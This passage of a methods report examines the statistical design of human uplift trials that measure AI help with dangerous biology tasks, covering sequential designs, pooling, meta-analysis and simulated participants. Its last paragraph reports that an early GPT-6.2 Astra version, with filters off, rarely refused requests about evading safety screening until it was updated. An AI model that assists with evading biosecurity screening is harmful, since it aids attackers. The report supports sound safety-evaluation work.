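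The loss of power from unequal allocation is clearest with two arms. If three quarters of the participants in the running example ended up in the AI arm, power for the medium effect would fall from 86% to 76%. With several arms, moving people away from weak models can raise power, but only if the control arm keeps its share. Changing the chances of assignment during a study also causes bias if scores drift. Suppose the AI has no effect, everyone's scores rise by 0.3 in the second half of the study, and three quarters of recruits in that half go to the AI arm. A simple comparison would then show an uplift of 0.08, because the AI arm has more of the later, higher scores. Comparing the arms within each half removes this bias. RECOVERY kept the chances of assignment fixed throughout, according to *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?*.

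An anytime-valid test keeps the false positive rate at 5% however often testers look at the results and whenever they choose to stop. It suits online studies in which results arrive every minute and testers don't want to plan the looks in advance. However, its threshold for significance is higher. In one common version, tuned to be most sensitive at the end of the running example, the difference after 150 people must exceed about 3.03 standard errors. Power for the medium effect is only about 60%, even if the testers check after every pair of participants.

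Older tests that check the results after every participant can greatly reduce the number of participants needed when outcomes are immediate. *Early Stopping* points out that most clinical trials can't use them because it may take months to learn whether a patient was cured, and the next patient can't wait that long. The same objection applies to uplift studies with long tasks.

### Whether sequential designs suit uplift studies

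No published uplift study appears to have used formal stopping boundaries, dropped arms by a preset rule or run as a platform trial. Nearly all of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners were ordinary trials with an AI arm and a control arm. Researchers have added new models partway through a study, as Active Site did, but only to an arm that already offered several models.

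The Active Site trial shows the main difficulty. All participants started the eight weeks together, so checking the results in week four could not have reduced recruitment. Stopping then might have saved four weeks of wages and materials, but most of the cost was fixed. Few participants could have finished all three core tasks by that point, because the researchers released the tasks at different times and participants had to pass cell culture before attempting virus production.

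Recruiting people gradually helps a study save places by stopping early only if tasks are short compared with the recruitment period. Suppose testers recruit five people a week for 30 weeks and decide whether to stop once they have 75 results. The 75th person joins in week 15. If the task takes two days, the testers can stop almost immediately and save nearly 75 places. If it takes eight weeks, they get the 75th result in week 23, when 115 people have already started, and stopping saves only 35.

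Testers could instead run two cohorts with a pause between them. Splitting the Active Site trial this way would have doubled its length to 16 weeks. Under the success rates in the original plan, the first cohort would have had about a one-in-four chance of crossing an O'Brien-Fleming boundary.

Checking the total number of successes across all arms would have been more valuable. The plan implied that about 30% of all participants would succeed, or 22 or 23 people in a first cohort of 76. At the rate the trial found, four or five would have succeeded. The researchers could have seen this without knowing who had used AI, and then given the second cohort more time or an easier main outcome. This check barely affects the false positive rate, because it doesn't show which arm is ahead. STAMPEDE similarly timed its interim analyses by events in the control arm alone.

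Another option is to use an early milestone for the interim look and keep the full task for the final test, as STAMPEDE did when it used failure-free survival for its interim looks. Romero-Severson and colleagues already recommend measuring success at key points along a protocol. The method assumes that any benefit at the end shows up at least as strongly at the milestone. This did not hold for virus production in the Active Site trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the LLM arm was slightly behind at the milestone and ahead at completion. In molecular cloning, the LLM arm was ahead at the milestone and behind at completion. Chance could explain both reversals, but a rule based on these milestones would have been unreliable.

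An early look would also exaggerate the final difference in success rates if AI mostly makes people faster, because the gap between arms would be widest partway through and then shrink as the slower group caught up. People in the LLM arm succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier than those in the internet arm, and saving that time could matter in its own right.

Studies with short tasks are better candidates for sequential designs, but Anthropic's two-day planning trials are too small. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten participants. Even with ten people per arm, an interim analysis halfway through would compare five with five, and the smallest possible p-value from a permutation test would be 0.8%. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary requires a p-value below about 0.5% at that point, so no result could stop the trial. Question-based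 studies like Zhang and colleagues' have short tasks and many answers, so they could use a sequential design with little change.

Stopping early can also reduce risk in studies of dangerous subjects. A study that finds strong uplift halfway through can stop before more people learn about biological threats, and the developer can add safeguards sooner.

### The danger of dropping an arm too soon

If a safety study wrongly drops an arm, a tool that helps attackers may look harmless, whereas the same mistake in medicine means that patients miss a useful treatment. When the testers in the worked example keep only the best of four arms, they have a 19% chance of dropping the one model that gives uplift of 0.5. Keeping two arms reduces this to 5%.

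These figures assume that a model helps as much at the interim look as at the end, but some tools take time to learn. One interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that they expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. A specialised biology program may be harder to learn than a chatbot.

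Dropping arms early can reduce power when the useful tool takes time to learn. Suppose such a program gives no advantage at an early milestone and 0.5 by the end, while the other three tools never help. At the interim look, nothing distinguishes the program from the other three, so it has a one-in-four chance of being kept. The power to detect its benefit is then between 13% and 17%, depending on how closely milestone results track final scores, compared with 29% for the fixed design, even with its small arms.

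Testers can reduce the risk by training everyone on their assigned tools before the first stage, or by setting the first hurdle low and keeping more arms. They can also let people who have already started in a closed arm finish the task, which costs much less than recruiting new people and shows whether the arm improves later. STAMPEDE continued to follow its celecoxib patients after closing their arms.

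An arm dropped early should not count as evidence of safety. With 15 people in that arm and 15 in the control arm, an estimated effect of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.72 standard deviations, which includes a medium effect and some larger ones.

### A continuous trial

A platform trial, such as STAMPEDE or RECOVERY, keeps a control arm recruiting while other arms enter and leave. Righetti mainly proposes running in-depth AI trials perhaps twice a year, but adds that if policymakers needed constant evidence, a similar "continuous" trial could keep recruiting people and observe how they do as companies release new models.

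A permanent trial would already have the laboratory, staff and ethical approvals in place for each new model. Righetti regards skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money, and the trial would keep a trained team together instead of building one each time. *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?* describes how effective drugs in a platform trial can become part of standard care. Similarly, a released model could move from its own arm into the set of existing tools that testers compare with the next model.

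Giving every new model its own arm would still require far more people than uplift studies have had. Testing the four frontier models released during the Active Site trial would require 315 people to detect a medium effect, as calculated earlier. Repeating that every eight weeks would require about 2,000 people a year, so a continuous trial would have to choose which models to test.

The results would also come after release. Righetti accepts this only where a release is partly reversible, for example when a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't undo the release if a trial finds uplift three months later.

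### Using control participants from earlier periods

Comparing a new model with everyone in a platform trial's control arm can make changes over time look like an effect of the model. The control arm accumulates people over the years, and those recruited before the new model's arm opened, called non-concurrent controls, were not part of the same random assignment.

Suppose a continuous trial recruits 50 people for its control arm and 50 for an older model in the first half of the year. In the second half, it recruits another 50 for each and opens an arm of 50 for a new model. Comparing the new model only with the 50 controls recruited in the same half gives 71% power for an effect of 0.5. Adding the earlier controls raises this to 82%. But if everyone's scores have risen by 0.3 since the first half, the combined control average is 0.15 too low. A new model with no effect would then appear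 to give an uplift of 0.15, and the false positive rate would rise from 5% to 14%.

The older model's arm offers a way to correct for this, because it was open in both periods. If its users' scores rose by 0.3, the testers can add 0.3 to the earlier control scores before using them. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, examine a regression that does this. The new model's estimated effect is:

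Effect = (N₂ − C₂) + w × [(O₁ − C₁) − (O₂ − C₂)]

N, O and C are the average scores with the new model, the old model and no AI, and the numbers mark the period. The first bracket is the ordinary comparison with concurrent controls. The second measures how much the old model's advantage over the control arm changed between periods. If time affected both arms equally, this change should be zero apart from chance. The weight w depends on the arm sizes and is 0.25 here. The adjusted control average has 25% less variance than the concurrent one, which raises power from 71% to 76%.

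That is about half of the gain from simply combining the controls, and it depends on the drift being the same in every arm. The table shows the error in the estimated uplift when scores rise by 0.3 between periods for different groups.

| Controls used | Power for 0.5 | Error if everyone's scores rise | Error if only control scores rise | Error if only AI users' scores rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
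| Concurrent only | 71% | None | None | None |
| All, combined without adjustment | 82% | 0.15 too high | 0.15 too high | None |
| All, adjusted for time | 76% | None | 0.08 too high | 0.08 too low |

The adjustment works well for changes that affect everyone, such as a more able group of recruits or stricter scoring. But many changes in AI research affect only some arms. If search engines add AI answers that the testers fail to block, scores rise in the control arm and the adjustment overstates the new model's uplift. As people get better at using chatbots, scores rise in the AI arms and the adjustment understates uplift, which is the more dangerous error in a safety study.

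Updating the old model also causes a problem, because the correction treats that arm as a fixed reference. Kelly and colleagues advise researchers to use one fixed model version throughout. In a long trial this needs the provider's help, and Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed guaranteed access to fixed versions as one solution. If the provider withdraws the old model, nobody new can join its arm, and the arm can no longer link later periods to earlier ones.

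With yes-or-no outcomes, drift can be equal across arms on one scale and unequal on another. If success rises from 10% to 20% in the control arm and from 40% to 50% with the old model, both gain ten percentage points, but the odds of success multiply by 2.25 in the control arm and by 1.5 with the old model. The usual regression for such outcomes works with odds, so it would treat these as different trends. In simulations where drift differed between arms, Bofill Roig and colleagues found that a false positive rate meant to be 2.5% could exceed 10%.

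Testers can fit a regression that allows the old model's arm to drift differently. This removes the bias, but the earlier controls then contribute nothing to the estimate, so the gain in power disappears. *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials* (Krotka, Posch and colleagues, 2025) proposes other ways of modelling time. Whatever statistical model they use, testers can't work out from earlier participants' scores alone how those participants would have done with today's internet and skills.

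Medical researchers mostly avoid the problem by comparing each treatment only with patients who joined at the same time. STAMPEDE and RECOVERY do this, as did seven of the eight trials in the review of added arms. A gain of five percentage points in power seems too small to justify a different approach in the main analysis of an uplift study.

A simpler continuous trial could still be useful. It might have two arms, one with the internet only and one with the best models available at the time, and report uplift every six months. Each result would have its own concurrent controls, and new models would not need new arms. With 150 people per half-year, each estimate would be as precise as in the original running example. Changes from one half-year to the next would be harder to detect, because each comparison involves four groups. Uplift would have to rise by about 0.65 to give the trial an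 80% chance of detecting the change.

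## Pooling results and borrowing from model-only tests

A study with four AI arms and a control arm can also treat the AI arms as one group. In the running example, this compares 120 people who had an AI tool with 30 who had none. The standard error is √(1/120 + 1/30), or 0.204, compared with 0.258 when one tool is tested against the control. If every tool gives an uplift of 0.5, power is 69% for the pooled comparison and 49% for each tool alone. The pooled comparison is also a single test, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

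The pooled test measures the average effect of the four tools, so tools with no effect reduce that average. The table compares the pooled test with four separate Bonferroni-corrected tests.

| Tools that give uplift of 0.5 | Average effect | Power of the pooled test | Chance that at least one useful tool is significant in separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 9% | 29% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 23% | 43% |
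| 3 | 0.375 | 45% | 51% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 69% | 57% |

The pooled test does better only when all four tools work. It is also a poor first test in a preset order if testers think only one tool matters, because the useful tool would then get its own test at most 9% of the time. This dilution is smaller in a combined-access arm, because participants can give up on a tool that isn't helping, while those in separate arms have to keep the tool they were assigned.

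The small control arm limits the pooled test. With 30 control participants, the standard error would stay above 0.183 even with unlimited AI users. With 50 people in the control arm and 25 in each AI arm, power rises from 69% to 82% for the pooled test, but only from 49% to 53% for each tool alone. Testers therefore have a much stronger reason to enlarge the control arm if they plan a pooled test than if they plan to test each tool separately.

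### Partial pooling

Testers don't have to choose between one average and four unrelated estimates. Partial pooling moves each tool's estimate part of the way towards the average for all the tools:

Partly pooled estimate = A + w × (own estimate − A), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

A is the average of the four estimates, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across tools. The standard error of one AI arm's average score is s, which is 1/√30, or 0.183, in the running example. Chance variation in the control arm shifts all four estimates equally, so s doesn't include it. If the tools' true effects differ a lot, τ is large, w is close to 1 and the estimates barely move. If the arms are small and the tools are similar, most of the differences between estimates are noise, and the formula removes most of them.

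Suppose the four tools have estimated effects of 0.00, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, with an average of 0.25. The results depend heavily on τ:

| Tool | Own estimate | Partly pooled, τ = 0.1 | Partly pooled, τ = 0.25 | Partly pooled, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

Four arms provide very little evidence about which column is right. The spread of these estimates suggests a τ of about 0.25, but the 95% interval runs from zero to about 1.1. The analyst therefore has to rely on a prior, an assumption about the likely values of τ made before seeing the data. The assumed τ matters for decisions about tool D, because the probability that its true effect exceeds 0.5 is about 57% if τ is 0.25 and about 25% if τ is 0.1.

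If the tools' true effects follow a bell curve with a τ of 0.25, partial pooling reduces the typical error in an AI arm's average from 0.18 to about 0.16. This useful gain requires no extra participants, but it is an average over all the arms. The estimate for an unusual arm can get worse, and that arm may be the one that matters in a safety study.

Suppose one tool gives uplift of 0.5 and three give none. If τ matches the actual spread, the partly pooled estimate for the useful tool will average about 0.37. If the study has nine useless tools instead of three, with the same 30 people in each arm, the estimate will average about 0.24. The useful tool is equally dangerous in both studies, but the extra arms reduce its estimated uplift to about half the true value. A developer who tests many weak combinations alongside a strong one could cause this underestimate by accident.

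Testers can make the problem visible by reporting the separate estimates next to the pooled ones. They can also pool only tools that they expect to work in similar ways, such as successive chatbots, and leave out a chatbot paired with a specialised biology program.

### Active Site's pooled estimate

Active Site used partial pooling across tasks rather than across tools. Only nine people had completed the main outcome, so after the trial the researchers fitted a model to success and failure on all five tasks, including pipetting and RNA measurement, which were outside the core sequence. The model pulls the tasks' estimated effects towards each other and allows for differences in participants' skill.

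*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* estimates that LLMs multiply the chance of success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model and its priors are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. The probability that LLMs help at all is 85.5%, comparable to a one-sided p-value of about 0.15.

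For the core sequence, the raw ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The model's pooled ratio is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate moved from below 1 to above 1 because the LLM arm had done better on four of the five tasks. On a logarithmic scale, the pooled interval is about half as wide as the raw one. Without pooling, an interval that narrow would have required nearly four times as many participants.

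Much of this information comes from an assumption, and there are reasons to doubt the five tasks are alike enough to support it. Pipetting is mostly a manual skill, while the cloning task required participants to analyse DNA sequences, which the mid-2025 models did badly. Five tasks are also too few to show how much effects vary between tasks. Even if the researchers had measured all five effects perfectly, the 95% interval for the spread would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

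The tasks were also not independent trials, because participants chose which ones to attempt and had to pass some before starting others. The researchers accept that they can't cleanly separate the effect of LLMs on a single task from the effects of this design.

The researchers compared four statistical models, with and without pooling across tasks, and chose between them by how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. The other three gave broadly similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks. The pooled estimate is therefore more trustworthy than any one task's estimate, although all four models used the same five tasks and the researchers planned none of this analysis before the trial.

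The priors were weak and ruled out only implausible values. Stronger priors would have changed the estimate a great deal. The median forecasts collected by Parry and colleagues imply a ratio of 2.25. Combining the nine completions with a prior centred on that ratio would give an estimate of about 1.5, while a prior centred on no effect would give about 0.9. Both priors put 95% of their probability within a factor of 2.7 of the centre. Forecasts can help to plan a trial, but with so few completions, a prior based on them would largely determine its result.

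The pooled estimate is most useful for its upper limit, which makes a fivefold uplift on a typical task look very unlikely. Parry and colleagues' forecasters associated an uplift that large in such a trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. But if the probabilities follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one-in-eight chance that mid-2025 LLMs at least doubled success on a typical task.

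### Combining separate trials

A meta-analysis combines estimates from several trials. The simplest version assumes that all the trials measure the same effect and gives more weight to the more precise ones. A random-effects meta-analysis allows the true effect to differ from trial to trial, with standard deviation τ. It weights each trial by 1/(s² + τ²), where s is now the trial's standard error.

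Suppose three teams each run a two-arm trial with 150 people, and the average true effect is 0.25. If the true effect is the same in every trial, the combined standard error is 0.094 and power is 76%, compared with 33% for one trial. If true effects vary between trials with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.2, the standard error rises to 0.149 and power falls to 39%, even if the analyst knows τ. In practice the analyst has to estimate τ from three results, and a t-test on those results has a threshold of 4.30 standard errors, which lowers power to about 17%.

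Three trials can have less power than one because the meta-analysis estimates average uplift across all the settings that the trials represent, while a single trial measures uplift only for its own task and participants. With a τ of 0.2, the analyst would need about 11 trials of this size for 80% power, compared with four if there were no variation between trials.

Uplift results vary widely between published trials, even for the same model. Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate uplift ratios from nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 appears to have had a ratio of 2.1 in the trial for its own system card, 1.5 in the trial for Opus 4 and 1.32 in a trial on reconstructing a virus. That range is wider than the gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 in the Opus 4 trial, where Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 1.7.

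Most of the nine evaluations could not be included in a meta-analysis, which needs each trial's estimate and some measure of its precision. Only two, RAND's exercise and OpenAI's 2024 trial, give both a ratio and a sample size. Four report only that their result was not significant. Averaging the reported ratios would probably exaggerate uplift, because the evaluations that omit a ratio all found no significant effect.

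No one appears to have published a meta-analysis of uplift trials on dangerous tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues blame incompatible tasks, scoring and reporting for the lack of cumulative progress. They want AI safety institutes to keep secure registries of results and combine data across developers, and they want funders to require researchers to deposit their data.

#### Shared protocols

A shared protocol would help more than a registry because it would reduce the differences between trials before they start. Teams could test different models but agree on the task, the scoring, the main outcome and what the control arm may use. They could also share controls to get more power from the same number of participants. If five companies each ran a trial with 75 people per arm, and one random assignment covered everyone, each company could compare its 75 AI users with all 375 controls. This would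 raise power for the modest effect from 33% to 51%.

Sharing controls between companies requires a common random assignment. If each company recruits its own participants, a comparison with another company's controls is not randomised, and those controls may be more skilled or have had better equipment. The companies can still calculate uplift within each trial and then combine the results.

When tasks differ, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest measuring how similar they are. Experts would rate each task on features such as complexity and the knowledge required, and researchers would check whether uplift on a safe task predicts uplift on a similar one. The idea is sensible, but the suggested standards are low. The paper's appendix recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the two tasks, which would explain only about 6% of the variation in uplift. It also gives a formula for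 the chance that a safe task meets this standard. With the illustrative coefficients, even two tasks with a similarity of zero would have a 68% chance, so the formula needs real data before anyone relies on it.

#### Borrowing earlier controls

Testers could also reuse the control arm from an earlier trial. A platform trial can correct for changes over time by using an arm that stays open, but separate trials usually have no such arm. Testers can instead give the earlier participants less weight, using a prior for how much control scores may have changed.

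If d is the standard deviation of that change, n earlier controls are worth this many current ones:

Equivalent current controls = 1/(1/n + d²)

With a d of 0.2, 75 earlier controls provide about as much information as 19 current ones, and no number of earlier controls could provide more than 25 current ones would. In the study with four AI arms, 19 extra controls would still raise power for the medium effect from 49% to 58%.

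Borrowing earlier controls biases the uplift estimates when scores without AI have changed more than expected. If today's participants would score 0.3 higher than the earlier ones without any AI, every model in the study appears to give an extra uplift of about 0.12. Some priors automatically give the earlier controls less weight when their scores differ from those of current controls. But with 30 current controls and 75 earlier ones, a change of 0.3 has only a 28% chance of being statistically significant, so such a prior would often fail to make this adjustment.

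Baselines can change a lot. If Active Site had used its pilot estimate of 18.8% as control data, the LLM arm's 5.2% would have looked like evidence that AI seriously harms novices' performance.

#### Different generations of models

Age also makes trials harder to combine. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) used 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 to repeat the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. They fitted a trend to each effect and counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger.

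These findings concern how models behave, not how much they help people, so the percentages don't transfer directly to uplift, but the pattern is still informative. Most of the expired findings were errors that newer models no longer make, such as inventing citations, while the findings that lasted mostly concerned preferences and judgement. A trial that found little uplift because the model gave wrong answers is therefore likely to become outdated quickly. If uplift was low because participants asked poor questions or lacked manual skill, the result may last longer, although better models can help with poor questions too.

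### Rereading the transcripts

Either cause could explain Active Site's results, and the trial's records contain evidence about which one did. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, reconstructed what participants did and read their conversations with the models, without recruiting anyone new. They began with a part of the cloning task that participants could do entirely on a computer, which was choosing the right pieces of DNA from a set and a method for joining them.

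This step looked easy in the original analysis. Of the 77 people in the LLM arm, 60 requested materials, and the researchers counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people finished the task, so most seemed to have failed at the laboratory bench. But many of the "correct" requests included several wrong pieces along with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks for what people had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 people had used a wrong combination, and four more had used the right pieces but the wrong method.

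That left 29 people whose approach could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, which is 41% of that group compared with 21% of the original 56, so the manual work was probably less of a barrier than it had seemed. With so few people, the 95% interval for the 41% runs from about 26% to 59%. The 41% may also overstate how well the others would have done with a workable approach, because people who made the right choices may also have been more careful at the bench.

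Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes found in earlier models. In their summary graphic, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong pieces and the wrong method, a 2026 model gets both right, and the accuracy of advice rises over that period. The older models were also much worse at answering badly written questions, which novices are likely to ask. The researchers conclude that a trial with newer models could find greater uplift.

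Based on the recoded numbers, if all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished, or 32% of the LLM arm, compared with the 18% who finished in the internet arm. This is close to a best case for the models, but it gives testers a more realistic planning assumption than the original pilot did. Detecting a rise from 18% to 32% with 80% power would take about 150 people per arm.

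Replaying old questions can't replace that trial. It shows whether a new model gives the right advice, but not whether a novice would follow it. Once the new model's answer differs from the original, the participant would have asked something else, so the rest of the recorded conversation no longer applies. The same few people wrote all the questions, so replaying thousands of them adds little information about how other novices would do.

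### Testing the AI alone

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an AI-alone condition, in which the AI can repeat a task hundreds of times. This makes its average score very precise at little cost, but it is hard to know what that score implies about people.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a synergy ratio, which divides the score of people with AI by the score of people alone or of the AI alone, whichever is higher. A ratio above 1 means people and AI do better together than either does separately. The ratio was at most 0.51 on the molecular biology questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues and below 0.37 for identifying conditions in the Oxford medical trial, because the models did much better alone than people did with their help.

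These gaps mean that a model's own score can greatly overstate what people achieve with it. If better interfaces or more practice closed the gap, uplift could rise sharply without any change in the model. When the ratio is low, a low uplift result depends partly on how people use the model, so testers should be cautious about treating it as lasting.

#### Predicting uplift from benchmarks

Vaccaro and colleagues also propose a way to estimate uplift for new models from their benchmark scores:

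Uplift = β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + … + βₙ × benchmark n

Researchers would estimate the β coefficients from models already tested in human trials. For a new model, they would put its benchmark scores into the formula and run another human trial only as a spot check or if the predicted uplift crossed a preset limit. The benchmarks would vary by danger, such as graduate-level biology exams for biological risk and tests of exploit-writing for cyber risk. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the method but do not fit it to data.

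In the running example, predicting uplift from benchmark scores could be worthwhile. Suppose testers have studied four models with evenly spaced benchmark scores, with 30 people in each arm. If uplift rises linearly with benchmark score, the predicted uplift for the next model, which scores one step higher, has a standard error of 0.29. Testing that model directly with 30 users and 30 controls gives a standard error of 0.26, which is only slightly more precise and requires 60 new participants.

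The formula's predictions are only that good if the straight line continues past the models studied. Uplift might instead stay near zero and then jump once a model can get every step of a task right. Benchmark scores might also reach their maximum while models continue to improve, in which case the formula would predict no further increase in uplift.

There are also too few trials to fit a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. The table in Vaccaro and colleagues' review has nine uplift ratios, taken from five evaluations with different tasks, participants and scoring. A formula with three benchmarks and a constant would have four coefficients to estimate from those nine ratios. Most benchmark scores also rise together from one generation of models to the next, so nine results are too few to tell which benchmark matters. Active Site chose its models partly for their strong scores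 on biology benchmarks, and the LLM arm still did no better on the main outcome.

### Simulated participants

Some researchers use language models to simulate human participants. Testers could have thousands of simulated novices attempt a task with each of four chatbots overnight. The standard error would be tiny, but it would reflect only how much the simulated novices differ from each other.

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (Yang, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for this kind of substitution. If a model's training data represent the population well, its predictions of people's average response can come close to the best possible, at much lower cost than an experiment. But the proof also shows that the expected squared error approaches the natural variation between people plus the square of the model's bias, and that for a given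 kind of model, more data do not remove that bias.

The value of simulated participants in an uplift study depends on how biased the simulations are. If simulations of this type usually miss the true uplift by about 0.2, an unlimited number of simulated participants is worth about 100 real ones, split between two arms. If they usually miss by 0.3, it is worth about 44. This is a respectable gain from a cheap method, but the figures apply only if testers know the size of the typical error.

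Measuring the simulations' error requires trials with real people. Each 150-person trial has a standard error of 0.163, which adds noise to any comparison with a simulation. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a typical simulation error of 0.2 from zero, testers would need about 15 such trials with more than 2,000 participants in total, and with that much trial data they would have much less need for the simulations.

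The control arm is especially hard to simulate, because a language model playing someone without access to AI already has much of the information an AI would give them. Yang's analysis covers a similar problem, in which the model responds to one experimental condition as if it were another. If 20% of simulated participants in an internet-only control arm behave as though they had AI, and AI gives uplift of 0.5, the control average rises by 0.1 and measured uplift falls to 0.4.

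Yang requires calibration against human data and excludes both safety-critical uses and new kinds of experiment that have no close match in the training data. A trial of whether a new model helps novices with dangerous biology falls under both exclusions.

#### Combining real and simulated results

A safer approach uses the simulations only to sharpen a real study. Testers simulate a twin for each real participant, based on what they knew about the person before the study, and many further people from the same population. They then adjust the real average:

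Adjusted average = real average + λ × (average of all simulated people − average of the twins)

Suppose 75 real AI users average 0.30, their twins average 0.50, and 10,000 other simulated people average 0.52. The simulation is far too optimistic, but it is equally optimistic about the twins and the others, so subtracting the twins' average from the others' cancels the error. The difference of 0.02 suggests that these 75 people were slightly weaker than the population. With a λ of 0.3, the adjusted average is 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.306. Statisticians call methods of this kind prediction-powered inference.

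The gain depends on how well the twins predict differences between real people. If real and simulated scores have a correlation of r and the same spread, the best λ is about r, and the variance falls by a fraction r². Adjusting for a covariate with that correlation gives the same gain. Twins couldn't do much better than adjusting for people's background information directly, because they are built from that same information. In the Active Site trial, twins built from people's prior experience with biology and LLMs would have added almost nothing. With a correlation of 0.3, 150 participants give the same precision as about 165 without twins, however many people the testers simulate.

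A poorly chosen λ can increase the variance of the real average. For example, setting λ to 1 when the correlation is only 0.3 raises that variance by 40%.

### Choosing which arms get people

Model-only tests can save more participants by reducing the number of arms. Suppose one of four models gives uplift of 0.5 and the others give none. Testing all four with a Bonferroni correction has a 29% chance of detecting the useful model. If the testers choose two models first, power for each rises to 60%, so the two-model study does better as long as the useful model has at least a 49% chance of being chosen. Choosing at random gives it a 50% chance, so any benchmark that is better than guessing improves the study.

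Testers who choose only one model have 86% power, so they have to pick the useful model at least 34% of the time. The requirements rise to 57% with one arm and 69% with two if each result will stand alone and needs no correction.

Tests of the AI alone are also fast enough to guide these choices. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) assesses OpenAI's latest flagship model. SecureBio received access on October 26, 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on November 13, before the public release on November 17. The model's results on biology benchmarks were mixed compared with those of earlier models, with no distinct jump in capability. If a trial already had an arm for GPT-6 Astra, these results would be a reason to add the new model to a combined-access arm instead of giving it its own.

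The same assessment shows why testers need to compare refusals as well as benchmark scores before deciding that a new model can share an arm. With OpenAI's separate filters turned off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests in a test about evading safety screening, unlike earlier models tested the same way. For someone who had got past the filters, this version could have given more uplift than its predecessor even without greater biological ability. After SecureBio reported the low refusal rate, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test, so testers also need to record exactly which version their participants use.
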